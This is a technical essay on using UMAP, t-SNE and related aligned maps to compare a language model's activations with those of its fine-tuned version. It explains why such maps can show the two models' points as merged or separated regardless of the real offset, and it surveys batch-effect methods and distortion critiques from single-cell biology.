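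The share of neighbours preserved on each map is a fairer test. For activations from different layers of the image network VGG-16, this share was 0.57 for separate t-SNE maps, 0.55 for Joint t-SNE, which aligns points selectively, and 0.48 for Dynamic t-SNE, which aligns them uniformly. In this case, selective alignment reduced neighbour preservation only slightly, and uniform alignment reduced it considerably more. These figures are for t-SNE, but the same trade-off between aligning maps and preserving neighbours applies when we choose the strength of AlignedUMAP's penalty.

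### Using the map to find changes in neighbours

Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), in *Emblaze*, combined an aligned map with measurements from the full space. Their interactive tool can make the maps with AlignedUMAP and then applies Procrustes to reduce the remaining differences. The user can animate the points from one model's map to the other's, or display lines between matched points. The width and opacity of each line depend on

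$$1 - \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

with $k = 100$ by default. A point that keeps 80 of its 100 neighbours gets a faint line with a value of 0.2, however far it moves on the map. The tool also lists the neighbours that a selected group has gained and lost, and suggests groups whose neighbours changed in similar ways.

A language researcher used it on 5,000 phrases to compare BERT, an older transformer, with versions fine-tuned on a collection of common-sense facts. In the base model, a cluster of colour words had neighbours such as "blue umbrella" and "yellow ribbon", which share a word with the cluster but aren't colours. After fine-tuning, the base model's cluster of phrases containing "friend" dispersed, and "bagpipe" and "piccolo" joined a cluster of musical instruments. These examples supported the researcher's earlier suspicion that the base model relied too much on shared words.

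The neighbour lists provided most of this evidence, and the map mainly helped the researcher find where to look. Sivaraman and colleagues tested the tool with only three users and didn't compare it with another tool, so the study doesn't show that users find changes faster with the map than with a simple ranked list of tokens.

### When the matches are unknown

Matched pairs aren't always available, for example when two models use different tokenizers. Joint MDS, the method of Chen and colleagues, estimates the matches while it makes the map. It needs only the distances within each dataset, and minimises

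$$\text{stress}(Z_A) + \text{stress}(Z_B) + 2\lambda\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert z_i^A O - z_j^B\rVert^2.$$

$Z_A$ and $Z_B$ hold the map positions, and stress measures how badly each map reproduces the original distances. $P_{ij}$ estimates how strongly item $i$ in one dataset matches item $j$ in the other, $O$ is a rotation or reflection, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the matching. The method alternates between improving the matches and improving the maps, holding the other fixed each time.

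To score the matches, Chen and colleagues measured the percentage of points in the other dataset that were closer to each item than its true partner, then averaged these percentages. A perfect score is 0, and random placement would give about 50. On a two-dimensional map, the score was 0.96 for an artificial spiral sheet, but 17 and 20 for two biological datasets.

They also trained a classifier on the map positions of digits from one collection and tested it on those from another. Two dimensions were too few for this task, since the classifier was right only 15% of the time, compared with 60% with sixteen dimensions and about 10% by guessing.

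When two models have processed the same tokens, we already know which activations match, so estimating the matches would only add errors. The method also uses all pairs of points, which makes it impractical for large samples. A pool of 100,000 activations has about five billion pairs.

### Comparing graphs of clusters

*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises each model as a mapper graph in its main view, instead of placing individual activations. Each node is a small cluster of activations. The method sorts activations by length into overlapping ranges and finds the clusters within each range. It then links clusters that share activations, which is possible because the ranges overlap.

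TopoAlign lays out both models' graphs together. Within each graph, linked nodes attract and all nodes repel one another. Across the graphs, nodes that share tokens attract, with a force that depends on the proportion shared. A slider sets the strength of this attraction, and the finished graphs appear side by side. Matching by shared tokens doesn't require the models to have the same width, so Yan and colleagues could compare BERT-base, with 768 dimensions, and BERT-Tiny, with 128.

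They also compared two checkpoints from fine-tuning BERT-base to classify the meanings of words, mostly prepositions, in context. The data contained 4,872 annotated words and 57 categories. At epoch 2, after two passes through the training data, one region mixed two uses of "like", as in "it seems like it's healthier" and "I felt like I was in heaven". The model classified 64.5% of the words in this region correctly. By epoch 6 the two uses had separated, and accuracy there was 100%.

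This finding is more specific than a difference in the overall shape of two clouds, and the accuracy figures independently support it. The model was also fine-tuned to separate exactly these categories, so one would expect such splits.

All five researchers who tried the tool found that the aligned layout helped them find corresponding regions. One at first thought the positions of the nodes showed how close the clusters were. But the positions depend partly on the force that holds the two drawings together, as they do on an aligned UMAP map.

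### The constructions compared

| Construction | Are matched pairs used? | Can the clouds separate? | Can they be forced together? | Can new data be added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | No | Yes | No | Yes, with transform |
| Fit-and-transform | No | Not reliably | Yes, if the second model's activations are new | Yes |
| Parametric UMAP, trained on one model | No | Not reliably | Yes, if the second model's activations are new | Yes |
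| Parametric UMAP, trained on both | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate maps joined by Procrustes | Yes, after fitting | Individual groups only | Overall position only | Yes, to either map |
| Second map started from the first | Yes, at the start | Yes, by drifting | Partly, by the starting layout | Yes, to either map |
| AlignedUMAP, also used in Emblaze | Yes, throughout | Only against the penalty | Yes, with a strong penalty | A further dataset, with `update` |
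| 2-MAP | Yes, throughout | Only against the penalty | Yes, though the loss check limits it | A further dataset |
| Joint t-SNE | Yes, mainly where neighbours agree | Yes, where neighbours changed | Partly, where neighbours agree | A further dataset |
| Joint MDS | No, it estimates them | Only against the penalty | Yes, with a strong penalty | Only by refitting |
| TopoAlign | Yes, through clusters with shared tokens | Only against the attraction | Yes, with a strong attraction | Only by refitting |

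## Why can the same two models look separate on one map and merged on another?

Suppose fine-tuning adds one fixed vector to every activation at some layer and changes nothing else. A pooled fit draws the two models as one mixed cloud if the vector is short, and as two separate clouds if it is somewhat longer. Fit-and-transform draws a single cloud in both cases. These results follow from the neighbour lists and can be worked out by hand in a small example.

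### How long an offset has to be

Let every activation in the first model have length 100, and let its 14 nearest neighbours within that model lie at evenly spaced distances from 10 to 12. The second model's activation for each token is $b_i = a_i + v$, where $v$ is perpendicular to all of the first model's activations. The mean offset is then $v$ itself, and we write $s$ for its length. Distances within the second model are the same as within the first. Between the models, Pythagoras gives

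$$\lVert a_i - b_i\rVert = s, \qquad \lVert a_i - b_j\rVert = \sqrt{d_{ij}^2 + s^2},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $a_i$ and $a_j$. In a pooled fit with the default $k = 15$, each point links to the 14 other points closest to it, from either model:

| Offset $s$ | Distance to its match | Distance to the next point of the other model | Neighbours from the other model | Cosine similarity of a matched pair |
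|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10.4 | 6 of 14 | 0.9996 |
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 | 1 of 14 | 0.997 |
| 13 | 13 | 16.4 | none | 0.992 |

With an offset of 3, points from the other model are barely further away than points from the same model, so UMAP's nearest-neighbor lists contain points from both models, and the two sets of points mix on the map.

With an offset of 8, a neighbour at distance 10 in a point's own model has a counterpart at distance 12.8 in the other model, which is too far to be in the point's neighbour list. The point's only remaining link to the other model is to its own match. That match is its nearest neighbour, so UMAP gives the link the full weight of 1, while the other 13 links average about 0.22. The map should still look merged, with each orange point almost on top of its blue match.

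With an offset of 13, even a point's match in the other model is further away than all 14 neighbours from the point's own model. No links pull the two clouds together, so they separate on the map. Yet the matched activations have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and anyone who looked only at that number would conclude that the models were nearly identical.

The threshold is the distance to a point's 14th neighbour, which is 12 here. In real data, that distance varies from token to token. A rare token whose neighbours lie 30 to 36 away would still link to its match 13 away, while common tokens in dense regions would not. So the map could show some groups merged and others separate even if every activation moved by the same vector.

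The assumption that $v$ is perpendicular to everything roughly holds for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, which typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given difference between two activations. A cosine that small would change the distance of 16.4 by about 0.1. If the offset instead lies along a direction in which the activations already vary a lot, the second cloud slides along the first, and the two can still overlap even when the matched pairs are far apart.

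### A gap without a scale

An offset of 1,300 would give the same graph as one of 13, so the gap on the map depends only on the starting layout and the random pushes. In Debian's copy of the umap-learn code, the spectral starting layout places unlinked pieces of the graph separately. If there are two pieces, it centres one at $(1, 0)$ and the other at $(-1, 0)$, regardless of the true distance between them, then scales each to fit within 1 of its centre along either axis.

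With five or more pieces, the code uses the distances between their centres, but it first converts each distance $D$ into a similarity, $e^{-D^2}$. At a distance of 13, the similarity is about $10^{-73}$, so for activations on this scale, the code treats both centres 13 apart and centres 1,300 apart as completely unrelated.

If one pair of models has a gap twice as wide as another pair's, we can't conclude that its offset is twice as long, or even that it is longer.

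### The same activations under other settings

Changing `n_neighbors` can also join or separate the two clouds, even when the models stay the same. With the same offset of 13, the clouds are separate at the default setting of 15, but raising it to 50 can link them. If each point's 49th neighbour in its own model is at distance 13.5, its match at distance 13 is now included in its neighbour list, so every matched pair is linked.

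A larger sample has the opposite effect. Adding points brings the neighbours within each model closer together but doesn't change the distance between the two models' activations for a given token. If the cloud behaves locally like a ten-dimensional shape, ten times as many points reduce the neighbour distances by a factor of $10^{1/10} \approx 1.26$, so the range of 10 to 12 becomes about 7.9 to 9.5. An offset of 11 would leave every match linked in the smaller sample and none in the larger one. A pilot map with a few thousand tokens can therefore look merged even when the full map will look separate.

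It also matters whether the activations move together. Suppose each token moves by 13 in its own random direction, so that the mean offset is close to zero. Random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular to one another, and the distance between two points of the second model is now at least

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 13^2 + 13^2} \approx 20.9.$$

Each second-model point is 13 away from its match in the first model and about 16.4 to 17.7 away from the match's neighbours, all closer than any other point from its own model. Its nearest neighbours therefore all come from the first model, and the orange points appear scattered over the blue ones. The clouds merge even though every activation has moved as far as it did with the constant offset of 13. Separation on a pooled map is therefore a sign that neighbouring tokens moved *in the same direction*. Activations can move far and still give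 a merged map if their directions differ.

### How fit-and-transform removes the offset

Fit-and-transform searches for a new point's neighbours only among the fitted points. The distance from $b_i$ is $s$ to its match $a_i$ and $\sqrt{d_{ij}^2 + s^2}$ to any other fitted point $a_j$. Adding $s^2$ inside the root doesn't change the order of these distances, so the nearest fitted points are always $a_i$ and then $a_i$'s own neighbours, whatever the offset $s$. With an offset of 13, $a_i$ is 13 away and its neighbours are 16.4 to 17.7 away. With an offset of 1,000, those distances become 1,000 and 1,000.05 to 1,000.07.

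The weights don't reflect how far away the new point is, because umap-learn sets a new distance scale for every new point so that the weights of the 14 neighbours after the first always add up to $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$. For an offset of 13, the match has a weight of 0.38 and the others have weights between 0.27 and 0.29. For an offset of 1,000, all 15 weights are about 0.28. In both cases, $b_i$ starts at an average of the map positions of $a_i$ and its neighbours, and the later refinement pulls it towards those same points, so the orange cloud ends up on the blue one.

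The neighbour lists also stay the same if each token moves by a different amount in a different direction, as long as every movement is perpendicular to all differences between first-model activations. Fit-and-transform therefore misses any change that moves the second model's activations along directions in which the first model's don't vary, which is a serious defect if the aim is to find out what fine-tuning added.

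The umap-learn tutorial on transforming new data covers only a simple case, in which the new data should have the same overall distribution as the training data. Two models' activations don't meet that condition if their means differ.

There is a partial safeguard in the setting `disconnection_distance`, which drops neighbours beyond a chosen distance. According to the umap-learn API guide, its default is infinite unless the metric has a maximum value. If we set it to 12.5 in the example, a second-model point with an offset of 13 loses all its neighbours, and the code gives it no coordinates instead of a misleading position. Those missing points are then the interesting ones. (The setting also applies when fitting the original map, so it shouldn't be smaller than the usual neighbour distances.)

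### Do real models have such offsets?

Narrowly fine-tuned models do differ from their base models by a mean offset in their activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, is largely a study of such offsets in 33 model organisms. The organisms came from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and 20 of the organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

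For each of the first five token positions, Minder and colleagues averaged the displacement over 10,000 unrelated web texts. Averaging mostly cancels anything that depends on the content of a particular text, but the result still revealed the training topic. They inserted the average into a short artificial prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the organism type and model. For a model trained on false cake-baking facts, these tokens included "Culinary". When they added a scaled-up version of the average to this model's activations, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about cake baking.

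They then gave this material to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. A second model graded its answer from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning roughly that the agent had found the broad topic:

| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With the offset material, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| With the offset material, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
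| Without it, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The first row is the most informative here because the agent couldn't experiment on the models itself. The offset also extends beyond the opening tokens. Minder and colleagues tracked it up to position 128 and found that later positions generally carried less information, but still some.

The offset also affects the model's predictions. In three smaller models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation along the average difference with the original model's value. This made all three worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. The Gemma model got slightly worse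 on web text, but it also got worse when they replaced other directions, so we can't conclude much about the offset from its result.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and added up to 80,000 web documents. Adding only 4,000 reduced the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. The added text could also make a model absorb the false facts less well. This was clearest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest addition reduced the traces to the baseline.

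Minder and colleagues found little or no detectable trace after broad chat training, but we can't infer from this that ordinary chat models would mix with their originals on a pooled map. Their result concerns whether the offset reveals a topic, which depends on its direction, while separation on the map depends on its length compared with the distances between neighbours. A long offset could therefore exist without revealing a topic. A cake-baking model could also have a perfectly readable offset of 3 in the example above, and its cloud would still mix with the original's.

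### Batch effects in biology

Biologists encountered this problem earlier with single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. If two laboratories measure the same kinds of cells with different equipment, a map of the combined data often shows one group of clusters per laboratory instead of one cluster per cell type. Biologists call such systematic differences batch effects, and they call each separately collected dataset a batch.

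Akhmetova, Eichhorn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Transport Meets t-SNE*, as in the example above, that when a batch effect is strong, no nearest-neighbour link crosses between batches, so the map separates them completely. They also note that batch effects in high-dimensional data are often perpendicular to the biological differences of interest, and that several correction methods rely on this.

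One response is to link each cell in one batch to its nearest cells in the other, however far away they are. This works badly if the two batches form clouds that lie side by side, because most cells then link to the same few cells on the facing edge of the other cloud. The map pulls those edges together and leaves the rest apart, which biologists call the kissing problem.

Biologists have also used a version of fit-and-transform to deal with batch effects. Poličar and colleagues proposed placing one batch on a t-SNE map of the other. The method appealed to them because it can hide an offset between batches, which is also why it is unreliable for detecting one.

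### Links from optimal transport

Akhmetova and colleagues' own method, OT-tSNE, replaces the nearest-neighbour links between batches with links from optimal transport. Optimal transport can be pictured as moving sand: every cell in the first batch holds an equal share, and every cell in the second must receive an equal share. The method chooses the plan that minimizes the total of the amount moved times the squared distance. This plan matches the batches as a whole, and no cell on the edge can receive more than its share.

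Let $C_{ij}$ be the squared distance from cell $i$ in the first batch to cell $j$ in the second, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ the amount moved between them. OT-tSNE finds the plan

$$P = \arg\min_{\Gamma \ge 0}\ \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon \sum_{ij}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij},$$

subject to every row adding up to $1/n_0$ and every column to $1/n_1$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of cells. The second term spreads each share over several destinations, and $\epsilon$ controls how widely.

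A perpendicular offset doesn't change which transport plan is best. An offset of 13, for example, adds 169 to every $C_{ij}$. Because the amounts moved always total 1, this raises the objective by exactly 169 for every possible plan, so the same plan still minimizes it. Akhmetova and colleagues prove a more general case, in which every cell has its own shift, provided the shifts are perpendicular to the data and to the other batch's shifts. Each shift then adds a constant to one row or column of $C$, and since each plan's row and column totals are fixed, the objective again rises by the same amount for every plan.

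The proof holds for a fixed $\epsilon$. By default, OT-tSNE sets $\epsilon$ to the median of the $C_{ij}$, which grows with the offset and blurs the plan a little. The effect was small in the paper's test on handwritten digits.

That test used two batches of 1,000 MNIST images, with a separate shift for each digit in each batch. As the shifts grew, the share of images with a mutual nearest neighbour in the other batch fell from 98% to 11%, while the optimal-transport links hardly changed. This difference depends on the digits shifting differently. With a single perpendicular offset for the whole batch, nearest neighbours in the other batch also stay the same, for the reason already given for fit-and-transform. Optimal transport is useful when different groups move by different amounts, as they might if fine-tuning affected code more than prose.

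OT-tSNE also derives similarities within each batch from the transport plan. It then keeps each cell's 15 strongest links, divided between the batches in proportion to their sizes, and lays out the resulting graph with t-SNE. If two batches are the same size, about half of the links selected for each cell go to the other batch, however far apart the batches are.

The benchmark covered 23 configurations of various methods on seven single-cell datasets, with about 4,000 to 27,000 cells each. Akhmetova and colleagues scored how well each map mixed the batches and how well it kept cell types together, then averaged each configuration's rank over the datasets:

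| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| OT-tSNE | 2.0 |
| MultiMAP, a UMAP extension with nearest-neighbour links between batches | 4.4 |
| Seurat in 50 dimensions, then t-SNE | 5.4 |
| Placing one batch on a t-SNE map of the other | 16.1 |
| Batch-corrected t-SNE | 16.9 |
| t-SNE on the pooled data | 17.4 |

MultiMAP was slightly better at preserving the biology, and OT-tSNE was better at mixing the batches. In the example above, the perpendicular offset vanishes when we place one cloud on a map of the other. Real batch effects aren't exactly perpendicular, and this reference method ranked poorly, mixing the real batches much less well than OT-tSNE did.

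OT-tSNE performed worst on a dataset of blood-forming cells in which some cell types occurred in only one batch. The method has to match every cell's full share, so it matches a type that has no counterpart to cells of other types. Akhmetova and colleagues suspect this is why the map lost more of the biological structure in that dataset. The same would happen to a group of activations that only the fine-tuned model has.

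When two language models run on the same text, we already know which activations match, so there is little reason to estimate the links. More fundamentally, these methods are designed to make batches overlap, so an overlap on such a map can't count as evidence that the two models represent text alike.

### Subtracting each model's mean

The simplest correction is to subtract the average activation of each model from that model's activations before a pooled fit:

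$$a_i \to a_i - \bar a, \qquad b_i \to b_i - \bar b.$$

Subtracting each model's mean activation shifts its whole cloud without changing the distances within it. If fine-tuning only added the same vector to every activation, the two clouds will then coincide. If they remain apart, a shift common to all tokens can't fully explain the separation.

Subtracting the mean offset can also create a separation, which is easier to overlook. Suppose half the tokens come from web text and fine-tuning left them unchanged, while the other half come from chats and all moved by the same vector of length 26. The uncorrected map accurately shows the web tokens coinciding and the chat tokens separating. The mean offset is half the chat tokens' shift, so its length is 13. Subtracting it leaves the chat tokens 13 from their matches and moves the web tokens 13 from theirs in the opposite direction. With neighbours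 10 to 12 away, both halves now separate on the map, even though fine-tuning didn't change the web tokens.

One way to notice this is to split the average squared displacement into a shared part and a remainder:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\delta_i - \bar\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the mean offset. For a constant shift, the first term is everything. In the web-and-chat example, the left side is $26^2/2 = 338$ and the mean offset accounts for only 169 of it. A share of one half is a warning to look at the mean displacement for each kind of text separately before subtracting anything.

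The biological benchmark also gives some reason to doubt that equal means are enough. Batch-corrected t-SNE first makes the data uncorrelated with the batch label, which gives both batches the same mean when there are two. It ranked barely above uncorrected t-SNE. This isn't a clean test of mean subtraction, because the method's later steps differ from an ordinary pooled fit, but the result is consistent with real batches differing in more than their means.

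A stronger objection to subtracting each model's mean is that the offset may be what we were looking for. In the narrow fine-tuning study, the average displacement alone was enough to identify the fine-tuning topic for most of the model organisms. Subtracting the means there would have removed the clearest evidence of what the fine-tuning had done, and the merged clouds could have led someone to conclude that the models were much the same.

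Whether a difference counts as a batch effect depends on the research question. The batches in the single-cell benchmark included treated and untreated blood cells from lupus patients, samples taken on different days of a COVID-19 patient's illness, and neurons from male and female mice. A researcher has good reason to remove such differences when trying to recognise the same cell types in both groups, but not when studying the treatment itself.

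Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version is usually the second case, so the uncorrected map should come first, with the centred map beside it. The caption should give the length of the mean offset and the typical distance to the 14th neighbour within each model. Readers can learn far more about the separation from these two numbers, such as an offset of 13 and a neighbour distance of 12, than from the width of the white space on the map.

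## What else does the map distort?

UMAP would probably draw the two models' clouds at similar sizes even if one were ten times tighter than the other. So if the fine-tuned model's cloud covers half as much of the map as the base model's, that doesn't mean fine-tuning compressed the representations. Subtracting the mean offset doesn't help with this or with the other distortions below.

### Area and density

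Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, sampled 500 points from each of two round clusters with standard deviations of 10 and 1. UMAP drew the two clusters with comparable size and density, even though the data were already two-dimensional and could have been left unchanged. This happens because UMAP gives each point its own distance scale.

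UMAP evens out differences in density, so the map can hide a real compression. This also happens within a single cloud. If fine-tuning packs the activations for refusals tightly together, the map may show them as loosely spread as everything else, and a reader would conclude that nothing had changed. Spread is easy to calculate from the activations themselves, as their average squared distance from each model's mean.

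Sankaran and colleagues' software estimates how much the map stretches or squeezes the area around each point, and draws the result as an ellipse. A small ellipse means that a given distance on the map represents a large distance in the data. In their test, points in the wide cluster got smaller ellipses, which correctly showed the difference in width that the map had lost. On a map of blood cells, the ellipses varied in size and orientation between cell types, so the same distance on the map represented different distances in the data, depending on location and direction. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that variants of UMAP such as densMAP and UMATO preserve density better.

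### Gaps and outliers

*scBubbletree* compared map distances with distances in a 20-dimensional PCA space for 1.3 million mouse brain cells. At every map distance, the PCA distances varied widely.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how bad this can get. They measure the separation of clusters with the silhouette score, which for a typical point is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

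where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. For any clustered dataset, they prove that another dataset exists whose score is as close to zero as one likes, but which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps.

The proof relies on adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance. t-SNE computes the similarity of two points as $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ divided by the total of such terms over all points. Adding $C$ multiplies every term by the same factor, $e^{-C/2\sigma^2}$, which cancels.

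Fine-tuning could have a similar effect. In the earlier case, every activation moves by 13 in its own random direction, so each squared distance within the fine-tuned model grows by about $13^2 + 13^2 = 338$. If points were 10 apart within each of two topics and 30 apart between the topics, those distances become 20.9 and 35.2, and the silhouette score drops from 0.67 to 0.41. A t-SNE map of the fine-tuned model alone would look the same as the base model's, and a reader would conclude that the topics were still as distinct as before.

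The theorem covers only t-SNE. But adding a constant leaves the order of the distances unchanged, and UMAP depends mainly on which points are neighbours. When Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, UMAP's map of it looked broadly like the map of the real data, although some clusters changed places.

They also took 200 points that were all equally far apart and altered the squared distances by no more than about 1%. Different alterations produced strikingly different maps in both t-SNE and UMAP. The experiment shows that a conspicuous cluster can come from tiny differences in distance. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the alterations were designed to produce misleading maps.

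The map can also misrepresent how far away outliers are. Bergam and colleagues prove that a finished t-SNE map can't place a single point further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however remote the point is in the original data. In practice, it usually ends up much closer. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed most of the 50 fraudulent ones in with the others, while PCA kept them largely apart. Jeon and colleagues, however, consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers, partly because people did this best with those methods in an earlier user study. The disagreement may be due to the kind of outlier. An isolated point's nearest neighbours are all in the main cloud, so the method pulls it towards them. The map could therefore hide a handful of very strange activations produced by fine-tuning.

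A point at the centre of the data can distort the map more than a distant one. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their overall mean. In so many dimensions, nearly every point is closer to the mean than to any other point, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost all of them, and the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE map. A single such point affected UMAP less, but several changed the shapes of its clusters considerably. It is therefore unwise to add each model's mean activation to the table before fitting to mark the centre of its cloud.

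### Torn curves

UMAP can also cut a continuous shape into pieces. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) tested it on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. No setting recovered the sheet, and some broke it into separate islands. If UMAP broke up only one model's cloud on a shared map, fine-tuning would appear to have split one concept into several.

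Alignment can also tear a shape. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer language model, solve 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. They mapped the activations from which the model predicts the fifth digit of the answer. At the last layer, ordinary UMAP drew ten regions, one for each possible digit, with continuous curves running between them. The problems on each curve have the same digit sum in the column being predicted. If that sum is 1, the correct digit is 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the columns to the right carry 0, 1 or 2, so the curve runs from the region for 1, through the region for 2, to the region for 3. Many of the model's mistakes lie on the stretches between regions.

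Wen and colleagues then used AlignedUMAP to map all the layers together. Through layer 23, the points formed ten large clusters, one for each value of the previous digit, and each contained ten smaller clusters. At layer 24 the clusters collapsed into a single oval, from which the curves gradually emerged, but in the last layers the curves were broken into pieces. They call the breaks an artefact of AlignedUMAP, which penalises large movements between layers. By their account, the early clusters held later points in place and tore the curves as they formed.

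They have good evidence that the unbroken version is closer to the truth. An ordinary t-SNE map showed the same structure as ordinary UMAP. In the full 2,560 dimensions, the activations' distances from a reference point also changed steadily with how close the columns to the right came to producing a carry. Weakening the penalty and checking whether the pieces rejoin would test the explanation directly.

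In an aligned map of two models, the base model can have the same effect as the early layers. If fine-tuning turned several separate categories into a continuum, the alignment penalty could keep them separate on the map, and the fine-tuned model would seem to sort its inputs as before.

### Groups laid over each other

When Wen and colleagues moved from three numbers to four, the curves crossed and tangled on the two-dimensional map, but a three-dimensional UMAP separated them. Two groups that overlap in two dimensions may therefore be unrelated, so an overlap alone is not enough to conclude that fine-tuning merged two concepts.

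The map is also unreliable for judging how well two colours mix. Chari and Pachter examined cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, after software had merged the two datasets. They measured mixing by calculating the share of each cell's nearest neighbours that came from its own dataset. With one way of scaling the data, the datasets were well mixed in the full space but less mixed on the UMAP map. With another, some populations were completely unmixed in the full space but well mixed on the map. In a second comparison, two merging methods produced similar mixing in the full space, but one looked successful on its map and the other looked like a failure.

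These results are directly relevant to a pooled map of two models, which is built the same way but with models in place of datasets. Fit-and-transform has a related fault. When Chari and Pachter projected evenly scattered random points onto a finished map of cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells.

### Choosing the map that looks best

*All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that another run may change the map slightly, but changing n_neighbors can change it much more. On Chari and Pachter's embryo maps, some cell populations seemed to exist in only one of the two conditions at one setting, but merged into populations shared by both at another. The equivalent mistake with language models would be to conclude from one setting that only the fine-tuned model has a certain kind of activation.

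A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the map with the clearest separation will tend to find separation even when the models don't differ. If the separation score varies only by chance, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 20 independent maps will score about 1.9 on average. Maps of the same activations aren't independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it always makes the models look more separate. Lowering min_dist also makes groups look more separate, even though the links between points stay the same.

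The temptation to search for settings that separate the clusters is strong. Jeon and colleagues cite two studies in which clear separation between clusters was a key reason people preferred one map over another. Nearly all the papers they reviewed did not report settings such as n_neighbors or the seed, so readers can't tell how much the researchers searched. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers use such maps both to explore data and to confirm what they already believe, in ways that may bias their conclusions.

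It is safer to fix the settings before looking at the map, or to choose them by a rule that ignores which model each point came from. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a method that flags points whose positions on the map look doubtful and helps choose the settings of t-SNE and UMAP. Analysts who have already searched over settings can shuffle the model labels and repeat the search to see how much separation appears by chance. Showing several maps also helps, and Damrich and colleagues recommend it as protection against reading too much into any one of them.

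### Should anyone use these maps?

Chari and Pachter think such maps do more harm than good in exploring biological data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest on the map, scoring the difference from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no cells in common. The average score was consistently above 0.7. They also ranked cell types by how close they were to one another, and the rankings on the map correlated at no more than 0.4 with those in the full space.

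A neural network called Picasso arranges cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures of how well a map preserves distances between and within cell types, the elephant-shaped map scored about as well as t-SNE and UMAP.

Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, also argues against publishing UMAP plots, though he considers UMAP a powerful tool for exploration. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers in visual analytics, the study of interactive tools for exploring data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They consider both methods suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging distance, density or how far apart labelled classes are. UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use among the four major methods, and over 40% of the papers included no justification for the choice of method.

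Readers of a map coloured by model use it to judge how far apart two labelled classes are. Jeon and colleagues recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling for such questions, since both preserve distances better than UMAP does. Neither fully replaces UMAP, though. In the addition study, the first two principal components captured only 18% of the variance, and the fine curves collapsed on the PCA map.

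Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend the maps in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distance, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They therefore checked whether a cell's neighbours on the map shared its type. Over 90% did on the t-SNE and UMAP maps, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for PCA. However, every method preserved fewer than 40% of the exact neighbours, so a map can apparently replace most of a cell's true neighbours with other cells from the same area. The cell types came from earlier clustering, which might have favoured these methods, but simulated data with known types gave the same result.

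The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances, and they advise using them to form hypotheses and checking those hypotheses in the full space. They also say that they address only the elephant argument, so they don't answer Chari and Pachter's findings on mixing, which matter most for comparing two models.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the silhouette score, which was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full space. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in so many dimensions are misleading, and that preserving them may be undesirable. The proof by Bergam and colleagues supports the reading that the maps may exaggerate the clustering, since a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data that are barely clustered. Earlier theorems guarantee that t-SNE separates clusters that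 are far enough apart in the data, but they do not guarantee that clusters separated on the map are also separated in the data.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Trustworthiness, the score from the clothing experiment, falls when the map places points near each other that were not neighbours in the original data, and continuity falls when it separates points that were. Sankaran and colleagues credit Venna and Kaski with observing that improving one score tends to worsen the other.

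For a map of $n$ points and lists of $k$ neighbours, the formulas are

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in U_i} \big(r_{ij} - k\big),$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in V_i} \big(s_{ij} - k\big).$$

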